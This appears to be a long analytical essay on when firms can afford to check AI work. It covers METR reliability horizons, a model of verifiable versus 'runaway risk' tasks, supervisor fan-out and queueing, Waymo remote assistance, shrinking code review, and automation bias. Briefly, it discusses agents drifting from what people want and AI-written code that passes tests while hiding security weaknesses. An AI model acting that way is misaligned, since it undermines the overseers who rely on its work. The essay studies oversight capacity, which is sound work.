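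The order of steps also matters. In another of their examples, a job has two steps that AI does fairly well and two that it does badly. If the good and bad steps alternate, the fastest arrangement uses no AI and takes 28 minutes. If the two steps that suit AI are next to each other, the AI does both, a person checks once, and the time falls to about 24 minutes. An estimate of how many steps AI can do is therefore a poor guide to how much a firm will save.

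The gains from better AI also come unevenly. Demirer and colleagues describe a two-step job in which the firm uses no AI until the AI's quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, reaches 0.5. From there to about 0.92, the AI does the easy step and a person checks it. Above 0.92, the AI does both steps and the person checks only the final result. A small improvement in the model can therefore remove a step that a person used to do by hand, along with a chance to notice that something is wrong.

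In the longer run, the firm can also save money by hiring someone less skilled. A chain requires only the skill to check its last step, since no person handles the earlier ones. In the data scientist's case, the firm could hire someone who can judge whether a report reads well but can't tell that the AI fetched the wrong data. In the model, checks never miss anything, so the lower wage is a pure saving. In practice, a less skilled checker might miss more errors.

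Demirer and colleagues also tested the theory on data from many occupations, so their evidence is less tied to software than most research on agents. They combined ratings of which steps AI can do, records of what people use Claude for, and the order of steps in documented business processes. For a wider set of occupations, a language model supplied the order. AI did neighbouring steps together far more often than chance predicts. When similar steps appeared in different workflows, AI was also more likely to do them where it did the steps next to them. These data support the prediction about where AI does the work, but they don't measure whether anyone checked the steps in between.

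### How reliable an unattended system has to be

Under the break-even rule, a firm can stop checking once the error rate falls below the cost of a check divided by the product of the catch rate and the loss from an error. If a check costs $10 and catches 70% of errors, the AI's success rate must exceed about 71% when an error costs $50, 97.1% when it costs $500, and 99.7% when it costs $5,000. Even then, the AI's work must be worth more than the losses from its errors.

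METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* shows how strongly reliability limits the size of job a model can do. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human expert. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it should succeed half the time, and its 80% horizon is the length at which it should succeed four times in five. Both horizons measure human working time rather than the model's, and AI agents usually finish several times faster than people.

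In May 2026, METR put the 50% horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, at 16 hours or more, and warned that its test tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. The 80% horizon was just over three hours, according to Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon*. A firm could therefore give the model two days of human work in one assignment if it can accept failure half the time, but only a morning's work if it can accept failure one time in five.

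METR fits an S-shaped curve to its results, with success falling as tasks get longer. A similar curve through a 50% success rate at 16 hours and 80% at three hours gives a rough idea of which tasks could run unchecked at each level of loss.

| Loss per error | Success rate above which a $10 check stops paying | Task length at that success rate |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | 71% | about 5 hours |
| $500 | 97.1% | about 14 minutes |
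| $5,000 | 99.7% | less than 1 minute |

A longer job usually costs more to check, which would raise the tolerable error rate and allow somewhat longer jobs to run alone. The shorter times are also very uncertain. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more tasks, mostly very short ones, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly changes across tasks that take people between two and thirty minutes. Within that range, giving a model shorter tasks may barely improve its reliability, even if the curve suggests it would.

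The longer horizons are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that errors in the human completion times hardly changed the rate at which horizons double, but that a consistent error could move the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A three-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 1.3 to 7 hours. A reliable growth rate is therefore of limited use to a firm deciding what to leave unchecked, because that decision depends on the horizon itself.

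An average success rate also hides large differences between tasks of the same length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, succeeded in every run on about a third and failed in every run on another third. On the rest, its results varied from run to run. If a firm knew which tasks GPT-5 always completes, it could let it do those alone despite a poor average. These differences make a good risk ranking more valuable. They also weaken the chaining model, in which every new attempt has the same chance of success. Someone who kept asking GPT-5 to redo a task it always fails would spend more time on it than the chaining model predicts and never get a successful result.

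Most of METR's tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score the results. METR warns that agents do worse on messier tasks and when people judge the work as a whole. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements in November. The new tests include work that depends on judgement (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Models had to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of their designs useful. The models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

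Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares these measurements with figures on OpenAI's internal work. He finds that the 80% horizon on real research tasks grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than forecasts based on METR's chart suggest. He is a commentator arguing against those forecasts, and his comparison uses hardly any data from Anthropic, but his finding is consistent with METR's own warning about messy work. A refund desk or claims department should therefore measure reliability on its own cases before relying on a horizon from software tests.

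### A model of the whole economy

Catalini and colleagues extend the comparison between the value of a task and the cost of checking it to an entire economy. In the simpler version of their model, the cost to automate a task is

c(automate) = i / K,

where i is the difficulty of the task, from 0 to 1, and K combines computing power with recorded knowledge. The cost to verify the result is

c(verify) = w × t / S,

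where w is the checker's wage, t is the feedback delay and S is her experience.

Delay adds to the cost of a check even if the check takes little work, because someone remains responsible for the result until it is known to be right or wrong. A programming error can show up in milliseconds, while a venture capital investment may take years to prove good or bad. An experienced checker can often predict the outcome, which shortens the effective delay, but she also charges more. If she halves the delay but charges three times the rate, the check costs 50% more than it would with a less experienced checker.

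A firm automates a task if automation costs less than the wage, and it verifies the result if verification costs less than a budget B, the most it would pay for safety. These two conditions divide tasks into four zones.

| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| Expensive to automate | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

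Catalini and colleagues worry about the Runaway Risk Zone, where firms can cheaply produce work they can't afford to check. One of their examples is software that passes every test but contains a hidden security weakness. Another is an AI-run investment fund that earns steady returns while building up a risk of sudden collapse.

The verifiable share is the share of tasks in the Safe Industrial Zone. Suppose half of all tasks are cheap to automate, 60% are affordable to verify, and the two properties are unrelated. The verifiable share is then 30%, and another 20% of tasks are in the Runaway Risk Zone. If K doubles, every task becomes cheap to automate. The verifiable share rises to 60%, but the Runaway Risk Zone grows to 40%. After that, more computing power changes neither number, and only cheaper checks or a larger budget for them can raise the verifiable share.

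The model also includes a formula for how people may lose the experience they need to check AI's work. Experience grows with the time they spend on routine work or practice, and a fixed fraction fades each year. If 10% fades each year and staff spend half their time on routine cases, experience settles at 0.5 / 0.1 = 5. If AI takes over most of these cases and staff spend only a tenth of their time on them, experience falls towards 1, and every check eventually costs five times as much at the same wage. Staff could keep their experience at 5 by spending another 40% of their time on simulated cases, but that would use up all the time AI had saved.

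*In tomorrow's AI economy, what's the role of humans?* (2026), MIT Sloan's press release about the paper, describes the time people need for checking as "fixed by biology". This claim is stronger than the paper's model, in which practice and better monitoring tools can both lower the cost of checking. They may not lower it fast enough to keep up with computing power, but that would have to be measured.

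Part of the paper's conclusion comes from how it defines output. Catalini and colleagues write the total capacity for measurable work as

L(measurable) = T + s × A,

where T is the time people spend on such work, A is the amount of AI labour and s is the verifiable share. Unverified AI labour adds nothing, however good it is. A separate equation represents the harm it does:

X = (1 − τ) × (1 − s) × A,

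where τ measures how closely the agents follow what people want. If they follow it perfectly, τ is 1 and the harm disappears, but their unverified work still counts for nothing.

The firm with a million outputs would refuse to pay $10 for a check that saves it $7, so all its work belongs in the Runaway Risk Zone. If each output is worth $40, the unchecked outputs are worth $40 million before losses from errors and $30 million after them, but in the model they add nothing to the economy. Because the model values unverified work at zero, output in the model can't grow faster than people's ability to verify it. A fairer version would subtract expected losses from the value of unverified work, and the result could be positive for refunds and negative for bridge designs.

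The definition of verification causes a similar problem. Once a check becomes measurable, as when a program passes or fails a test, Catalini and colleagues count it as execution rather than verification, so verification always means the part that only people can do. If automated tests took over nine tenths of today's checking, they would still call the remaining tenth the bottleneck, even though firms would need far fewer checkers. Catalini and colleagues also assume, without measuring it, that letting AI check AI makes agents drift much further from what people want.

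Neither their claim that delay makes checking expensive nor the risk that firms will skip checks whose benefits go to other people depends on these definitions. To show that checking limits growth as much as they expect, they would need evidence that unchecked work loses most of its value once its errors are found. The OpenAI team that merged its agents' code with few blocking checks is a small counterexample, since its colleagues used the product.

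Catalini and colleagues also turn the harm equation into a limit on how much AI labour to deploy. If a firm can tolerate 1,000 bad outputs a month, verifies 60% of its outputs and expects 5% of the rest to depart from what people want, it can produce up to 1,000 / (0.05 × 0.4) = 50,000 outputs a month. If it verifies 80%, it can produce up to 100,000. But the firm needs a good estimate of the 5% to set this limit, and it can get one only by checking some of the outputs it had planned to leave unchecked.

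## How many AI systems one person can supervise

When AI systems occasionally need a person to step in, a firm has to decide how many systems to give each person. Giving her more reduces the time she is paid to sit idle, but makes it more likely that a system will wait for help or go wrong while she is busy with another. Robotics researchers faced this problem in the early 2000s and call the number of robots one person can run at once the fan-out.

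### How to calculate fan-out

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, calculate fan-out from two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot keeps working acceptably while its user ignores it. Interaction effort is, roughly, the time she needs to get it going again. The formula is

fan-out = (interaction effort + neglect time) / interaction effort.

Suppose an AI agent works for 27 minutes and then needs three minutes of a person's time. One person can run (3 + 27) / 3 = 10 such agents. She could run 19 if the agents worked twice as long unattended, or if each intervention took half as long. A clearer screen can therefore increase the number of agents she can supervise as much as a better model can.

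Longer neglect times don't help if they require much longer instructions. An agent that works alone for an hour after a 40-minute briefing has a fan-out of 2.5, while one that works for ten minutes after a two-minute briefing has a fan-out of 6. Olsen and Goodrich also point out that a slower robot has a longer neglect time, because it takes longer to reach the next obstacle, but may get no more work done.

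Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, tested a simpler version of the formula, in which fan-out is the time a robot stays active after a command divided by the time each interaction takes. People raced to find ten targets in a simulated maze with 18 robots available. They kept an average of 1.5 robots active when the robots stopped at every obstacle, and 5.1 when the robots planned a route around nearby obstacles, or 9.1 if the maze also had fewer obstacles. The 5.1 fell to 4.0 when a smaller display forced people to scroll.

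Olsen and Wood first tried to predict fan-out, the number of robots one person can control at once, by leaving each robot alone and timing how long it made progress. These predictions were too high because users anticipated problems and stepped in early, and they gave the robots short, easy goals because they didn't trust them with longer ones. A firm that uses benchmark results to estimate how long an agent can work unattended could overestimate fan-out in the same way.

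Each interaction also seems to take more effort when a person supervises more robots. When Olsen and Wood slowed one type of robot down, people kept 4.4 robots active instead of 1.6, but the estimated effort per interaction was about 40% higher. This is probably because people spent more time choosing which robot to help and remembering what it had been doing. Olsen and Wood could not observe this effort directly, so they inferred it from the other two quantities in the formula.

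### Why waits grow near full load

The formula assumes that a person can be busy every minute and that no two agents need her at once. In practice, requests for help bunch together and some have to wait.

Suppose the refund shop's AI passes difficult cases to a clerk, who needs three minutes for each on average. In the simplest queueing model, cases arrive at random, she handles them one at a time, and some take much longer than others. If her load is the share of time she is busy, the average wait before she starts a case is

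time per case × load / (1 − load).

If a clerk takes three minutes on average to handle a case and ten cases arrive an hour, she is busy 50% of the time and a case waits three minutes on average. At 14 cases an hour, or 70% load, the average wait is seven minutes. At 19 cases an hour, or 95% load, it is 57 minutes, 19 times the handling time. If ten clerks at 95% load share one queue, the average wait falls to about five minutes, because each case goes to whichever clerk is free first.

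When the number of agents is fixed and each one stops while it waits for help, the queue can't grow forever, but more and more of the agents sit idle. The next table applies a standard queueing model to the agents that work for an average of 27 minutes and then need an average of three minutes of help, assuming that both times vary randomly.

| Agents per person | Share of time the person is busy | Agents working at an average moment | Average wait for help |
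|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 48% | 4.3 | 1.6 minutes |
| 8 | 71% | 6.4 | 4 minutes |
| 10 | 83% | 7.5 | 6 minutes |
| 15 | 98% | 8.8 | 16 minutes |
| 20 | almost 100% | 9.0 | 30 minutes |

Going from 10 to 20 agents adds only 1.5 working agents and leaves the supervisor no time to look at anything except the next request.

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, studied these delays with simulated military drones. They add waiting time to the formula:

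fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1.

If the agents in the earlier example wait three minutes on average, fan-out falls from 10 to 27 / 6 + 1 = 5.5. In the drone simulation, waiting cut the predicted number of drones per operator by up to 67%. Most of the delay came from operators not noticing that a drone needed them, rather than from the queue. Even when the drones were highly automated and operators dealt only with exceptions, waiting cut the number by 36%. Cummings and Mitchell also cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. Staying under that limit would mean about eight agents per person in the table, rather than ten.

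The queueing arithmetic applies to any kind of work, but the 70% limit comes from people supervising vehicles, often under time pressure. A clerk checking a list of refunds may be able to work at a higher load. She may also be slower to notice a problem, because a wrong refund is harder to spot than a vehicle that has stopped or drifted off course.

### Driverless taxis

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, has one of the highest publicly known ratios of machines to supervisors. Waymo (2026) reported that, as of 17 February, it had a fleet of 3,000 vehicles and about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any given time, or about one assistant for every 43 vehicles.

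The ratio counts the whole fleet, including parked cars. Waymo's cars drove just over four million miles a week, or about 24,000 miles in an average hour. If they average 15 to 20 miles an hour, then 1,200 to 1,600 of them are driving at an average moment, which is about 17 to 23 per assistant. Covering 70 posts around the clock also takes about 300 people working 40 hours a week, or one employee for every ten cars. These figures may be out of date. By September 2026 Waymo operated in 13 metropolitan areas and did not disclose its exact fleet sizes, according to Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*

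Futurism quotes Waymo as saying that its assistants answer specific requests for information from the driving software, which can use or reject their advice. They do not drive the cars. In rare circumstances they could move a stopped car, but Waymo told Congress that they had never done so on American roads, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). The assistants therefore resemble the solvers in Ide and Talamàs's model, who receive only the problems that others can't solve.

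Calculating fan-out requires knowing how often the cars request help. Senator Markey's office asked seven companies, including Waymo, Tesla and Zoox, for this information, but none disclosed it, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Waymo's figures do set an upper limit on the average amount of help per ride. Seventy assistants provide about 700,000 minutes of attention a week, and the cars give more than 400,000 rides, so each ride can receive at most about 1.8 minutes of help on average. If the assistants are busy 70% of the time, the average is about 1.2 minutes.

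Waymo claims its cars had 90% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers across 127 million miles, but critics dispute this, according to Futurism. Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Have 16 Times Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) reported a newer claim in August, equivalent to about 94% fewer. Both figures come from the company, which also chooses the cities and roads where its cars operate. A fair comparison needs human drivers on similar roads at similar times, and serious crashes are so rare that a few more or fewer could change the result.

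Even if the claim is right, it doesn't show that one assistant per 43 cars is enough. The crash rate depends on the software, the sensors and the choice of routes as well as the remote help. Waymo would have to compare crashes and delays at different staffing levels to find out what the assistants contribute.

The high ratio depends on two features that many office tasks lack: a car can usually stop and wait when its software can't handle a situation, and the software can often detect when this happens. A refund system may not detect that it is paying a fraudster, so even if the shop assigned 43 copies of it to each clerk, somebody would still need to check a sample of the decisions the copies made without a clerk.

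### A company that doubled its output

Code review is a harder test than remote assistance, because reviewers are supposed to look at everything. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer announced a target for engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged per month within a year.

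The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. More developers were active too, so the total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level. The number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, which doubled the load on each one.

The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a person wrote a review comment fell from about 39% to about 21%. The share that an automated reviewer checked rose from about 19% to about 84%. The next table applies these percentages to a company whose pull requests grow from 100 to 310.

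| What people did with the pull request | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed it with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Reviewed it without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| Did not review it | 11 | 99 |

The total number of reviews with comments at the company rose by about two thirds, only slightly faster than the number of reviewers. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. The number of pull requests that nobody reviewed rose ninefold.

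A reviewer who approves a change without comment may have read the code and found nothing wrong. However, spending less time on each review is an easy way to raise fan-out. A reviewer who spends one minute on a change instead of ten can handle ten times as many, but she will probably catch fewer errors (a later section explains why even careful reviewers miss them).

The company's delays fit the queueing model. He and colleagues measured the time from a pull request's first commit (saved change) to the final decision. The slowest tenth of pull requests took at least 66 hours at the peak in 2025, and this threshold then fell. For pull requests that received a human comment, the threshold peaked at 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026, compared with 63 before the increase. Careful review therefore remained slower than it had been. The company reduced the overall delay by sending fewer changes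 through careful review, and late in the study it began to approve some automatically.

#### What the study can show

He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI with the output of coworkers whose AI use didn't change in the same months. This removes the effects of permanent differences between developers and of anything that affected everyone at once. Their main estimate is that AI use raised a developer's output to about 1.5 times its earlier level by April 2026. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and continued to grow with use.

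Developers chose when to start using the tools and how heavily, so someone about to have a productive year may have been quicker to adopt AI. Estimates of the average gain after adoption range from about 14% to 42% depending on the statistical method, and one of the stricter methods gives a result that chance could explain. For these reasons, He and colleagues are more confident that AI raised output than about how much.

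They also tested whether developers had simply split their work into smaller pieces. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and bug fixes and new features increased faster than routine maintenance. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. These checks make it unlikely that developers were just gaming the target, but don't show how much the extra code was worth.

The evidence on review is weaker than the evidence on output. It comes from one company over time, with no similar company for comparison, so it can't separate the effect of AI from the effect of the company's decisions about review. In any given month, people were about as likely to review AI-written pull requests as other pull requests. Human review therefore seems to have declined because of total volume and company policy, rather than because people were more lenient towards AI.

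The share of pull requests that reverted earlier changes stayed about the same or fell slightly. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But a team reverts a change only after somebody notices a problem, and the months with the least human review came at the end of the study, leaving little time for problems to appear. The revert rate also doesn't capture code that works but is hard to maintain, which a later section covers.

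The company is an unusually favourable case for AI. It didn't limit spending on AI tools, and the gains were much larger in newer code than in code from before 2022. An insurer that used AI to triple the number of claims it decided would have the same shortage of reviewers, but probably without the automated tests that programmers have or their ability to undo changes easily.

### Review in public repositories

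*On Autopilot?* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026) compared pull requests from the same popular public code repositories over the same periods. When a person had worked with an AI agent, 79% of the merged pull requests had no comment or review from anyone else, compared with 19.8% when people worked without one.

The gap was widest among contributors who had written none of the project's existing code. About 87% of their merged AI-assisted pull requests received no outside feedback, according to the detailed results (about 80% in the paper's abstract). Without AI, such newcomers received more reviews than established contributors.

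The person who worked with the agent may still have read the code counted in these figures, and so may a maintainer who merged it without comment. Gao and colleagues suggest that people may use agents mainly for easy changes, which need less review, but they did not test this.

Only 1.3% of the pull requests that agents opened from their own accounts closed without human feedback. This is probably because of how feedback was counted, not because projects watch independent agents more closely. The count excludes feedback from whoever created the pull request. If an agent created it, instructions from the person directing the agent count as feedback, but if that person opened an AI-assisted pull request herself, her own review of it wouldn't count. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Duma and colleagues that supports this explanation. The study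 found that people who commented on AI-generated pull requests were often steering the agent rather than reviewing its work independently.

Rahman and colleagues also cite Zhong and colleagues' analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. This is compatible with Gao and colleagues' result, because Zhong and colleagues looked only at reviews that took place, while Gao and colleagues also counted pull requests that nobody discussed. Projects may be skipping review for most AI-assisted changes and spending longer on the rest.

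In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) found that leading open-source AI projects were producing more code with fewer human review comments per line. AI agents can write long-winded code, so comments per line could fall even if reviewers worked as hard as before. Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors choose some contributions and question the people responsible, who must explain the work without help from AI. Work on a contribution would stop if nobody could explain it. The audits would take far less time than reading everything, but would cover only a sample.

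Reviewers can also handle more changes if each one comes with the evidence they need. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners with code review experience and found that most did not reject AI-written changes on principle. They were more willing to review a change if it was limited in scope, came with an explanation and test results, and had a person who would answer questions and maintain the code later. Without these, the reviewer has to do the missing work. The survey covers what reviewers say they do, not how much time they save, but a refund shop could measure the saving directly. If its system attached the order, the customer's photograph and the relevant rule to each proposed refund, and this cut the time for a proper check from two minutes to one, the same clerks could review twice as many refunds.

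## Whether a human in the loop improves the result

Having clerks review refunds faster helps the shop only if they make better decisions than the system, because they can stop correct refunds as well as wrong ones.

### Teams against the better of the two

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from more than 100 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI that sort or predict rather than write. It compared people using AI with whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. On average, people using AI did worse by 0.23 standard deviations, or 2.3 points on a test where scores have a standard deviation of 10 points.

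The teams tended to outperform the better of the person and the AI working alone when the person was better, and to do worse when the AI was better. In one experiment, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. In another, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. Teams also did worse than the better of the two on decision tasks. They did significantly better on creative tasks, such as writing, than on decisions, but only about a tenth of the results came from creative tasks, too few to show that teams beat the better of the two there.

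Checkers can make a good system worse by introducing more errors than they fix. Suppose clerks catch half of the refund system's wrong decisions but also reverse 5% of its correct ones. Each request gets a yes or a no, so reversing a correct decision always creates an error.

| System's error rate | Errors the clerks miss | Errors the clerks create | Final error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 4% | 14% |
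| 10% | 5% | 4.5% | 9.5% |
| 5% | 2.5% | 4.8% | 7.3% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 5% | 5.5% |

At these rates, the clerks improve the results only while the system is wrong more than about 9% of the time. A shop that keeps the same approval step through several model upgrades might not notice when the error rate falls below that. Even a few wrong reversals can make checking cost more than it saves. In the earlier example, an approval cost a dollar and saved $2.40. If the clerk also reversed 2% of correct decisions, at the same $80 per error, the saving would fall to 86 cents, less than the approval costs.

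Vaccaro and colleagues' comparison is slightly biased against human-AI teams. They use the experiment's results to decide whether the human or the AI was better alone, so a lucky score for either one raises the standard the team has to meet. This bias matters most where people and AI are about equally good, and it can't explain teams' large losses where the AI was far ahead.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the 2024 analysis for generative AI, with almost entirely new studies. By late October 2026 they had 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people without it by 0.53 standard deviations. Only 171 of the results also tested the AI alone, and in those the teams did 0.35 standard deviations worse than either the person alone or the AI alone, whichever was better. Stronger models have therefore not closed the gap found in 2024. They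 may have widened it, but the two estimates are too uncertain to tell.

Teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but the experiments also differed in many other ways, so the division of labour may not be the cause. The average is also a poor guide for any single firm, because results varied widely. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and Vaccaro and colleagues checked only 30 papers at each stage. They excluded papers that weren't peer reviewed, which come out sooner, so many of the models in the analysis are probably older than those firms use now.

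### Three ways to divide the work

Radiologists commonly use AI as an adviser and make the diagnosis themselves. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested this arrangement with 227 professional radiologists and chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The radiologists saw an X-ray either alone or with the AI's estimate of the probability of disease, the patient's clinical history, or both. The study measured accuracy by how close the radiologists came to the combined judgement of five specialists.

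The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Yet seeing its predictions did not make them more accurate on average and slowed them by about 4%. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI did not have, did make them more accurate.

The radiologists did not ignore the AI. Their estimates moved about 18% closer to its predictions. They gained when it was confident that a condition was absent and lost when it was unsure, and the two effects cancelled out. Agarwal and colleagues trace the losses to two mistakes. They estimate how radiologists combined the two sources of information with the equation

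log-odds with AI = b × AI's evidence + d × own log-odds,

where the odds are the chance that a condition is present divided by the chance that it is absent. Someone who weighed everything correctly would have b = d = 1. For the radiologists, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88. Suppose a radiologist thinks a condition has a 20% chance, and the AI's prediction is strong enough to multiply the odds by four. She should move to 50%, but with these weights she moves only to about 30%.

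The other mistake was to treat the AI as an independent second opinion, although its prediction was based on the same X-ray. If the AI flags a shadow that the radiologist has already considered, the warning adds little. In 22.5% of assessments, this mistake led radiologists to revise their judgment in the wrong direction, so even a small move towards the AI's prediction made them less accurate.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that a hospital should give most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone. The AI did better than an assisted radiologist when it was confident that a condition was absent, and radiologists did better than the AI when it was unsure. If radiologists learned to combine the information correctly, many more cases would go to a radiologist with AI help. The experiment used an algorithm from 2019 and past cases in which no patient was at risk, and the specialists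 could be wrong.

Records from live use are harder to interpret. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) examined an AI that checks scans for blood clots in the lungs. When radiologists had diagnosed a clot and the AI had not, both found no clot in 54% of follow-up scans. The radiologists may have been wrong the first time, or treatment may have dissolved the clot.

A recruitment firm filling jobs in the Philippines divided the work differently, with AI collecting information and people making decisions. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) randomly assigned applicants for entry-level customer service jobs to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters then reviewed every interview, along with a standardised test, and decided whom to hire. Of about 70,000 applications, 53,660 were in the direct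 comparison of human and AI interviewers, according to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026).

At one firm, 9.73% of the applicants interviewed by an AI received an offer, compared with 8.70% of those interviewed by people, according to Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*. The applicants the AI interviewed were also 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to stay at least a month. About 60% of the firm's recruiters had expected the AI's interviews to be worse. The retention figures count against the possibility that the AI led to more offers by making weak applicants look good. In a later version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) also report no decline in the productivity of the people hired. They think the AI helped mainly by being more consistent than a large group of recruiters.

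Applicants refused to continue with an AI in 5% of cases, and 7% of interviews had technical problems. Recruiters also needed about twice as long to review the AI's interviews, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*, perhaps because they had not taken part in them. Automating one step can therefore increase the time needed for review at the next.

The experiment is good evidence that AI can take over structured interviews. It can't show whether the recruiters made better decisions than the AI would have, because the AI never made the decisions. Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory post at the firm after the study ended.

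Sweden's MASAI trial tested using AI to decide how much human checking each mammogram gets. In standard Swedish breast screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the trial's AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*.

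AI-supported screening reduced reading work by 44% and found 29% more cancers, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. The saving implies that only about one mammogram in eight had two readers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) examined what the screening had missed by counting interval cancers, those diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next round. Among 105,934 women, the rate was 1.55 per thousand with AI and 1.76 without. The difference could be chance, but the trial met its aim of ruling out a rate more than 20% higher with AI.

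Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, without increasing false alarms. Some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm, as with any screening, but the improvement was in invasive cancers and not in the earliest kind, which is less likely to become dangerous. The trial can't separate the effect of the sorting from that of the marks on the image. It supports replacing a second reader with AI for most women, but it didn't test screening without a human reader.

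The two arrangements that gave people and AI different jobs did better than the one in which both judged the same X-ray. This agrees with the pattern in *AutoAnalysis*, although three experiments in different fields can't establish it.

### Why people miss errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) measured it in clinicians. They chose the right treatment 62% of the time without AI, but only 50% of the time when they saw an inaccurate AI prediction. When the researchers withheld the inaccurate predictions, accuracy was 55%. In those cases, clinicians more often left patients who needed treatment untreated, perhaps because they took the missing prediction as reassurance. This happened only among clinicians who had not used AI in their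 practice.

Agarwal's radiologists, by contrast, gave the AI too little weight, and so did people in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment with less precise AI advice. The findings are compatible because a person can follow an AI too little when it is right and too much when it is wrong. Telling people to trust the AI more reduces the first kind of error but increases the second, so they need a way to tell when the AI is right.

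A reviewer's seniority may also affect whether they correct the AI. In *Challenges for Responsible AI Design and Workflow Integration in Healthcare* (2024), a case study of AI that checks the position of feeding tubes on X-rays, clinicians worried that junior colleagues would not be confident enough to overrule the AI. A firm that gives checking to its newest staff because they are paid less may have the same problem.

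People also stop noticing errors when errors are rare. *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge on industrial plants and other automated processes, points out that designers automate a process because they consider its operators unreliable, then ask the same operators to watch for the machine's failures. The paper cites research showing that even a motivated person can't keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. Operators may also be unable to follow the machine's decisions, since it can use more information and work faster than they can.

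A refund clerk who approves 30 requests an hour sees about ten wrong decisions in an eight-hour day if the system's error rate is 4%. At 0.1%, she sees about one every four days. As the system improves, she gets less practice at recognising errors and has less reason to expect them. Passi and Singh similarly argue that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one.

#### Approval as a routine

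The best current data on routine approval come from software development, where users of Claude Code approve 97% of requests. Even a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% if one request in a thousand were dangerous, so the high rate doesn't by itself show that users are careless.

A test with known dangerous commands is more informative. Hyrax, a company blog, reports that people in a test by Anthropic blocked 143 of 1,053 such commands (13.6%). The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic used the test to justify replacing manual approval with this check, so an independent replication would be useful. Testers may also take less care than people whose own files are at risk.

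With a catch rate of 13.6%, an approval in the refund shop would save 0.04 × 0.136 × $80 = 44 cents, less than half its cost of a dollar. The shop shouldn't rely on a catch rate from software, but it can measure its own by adding known errors to the clerks' queue. Airports similarly insert images of weapons into baggage scans.

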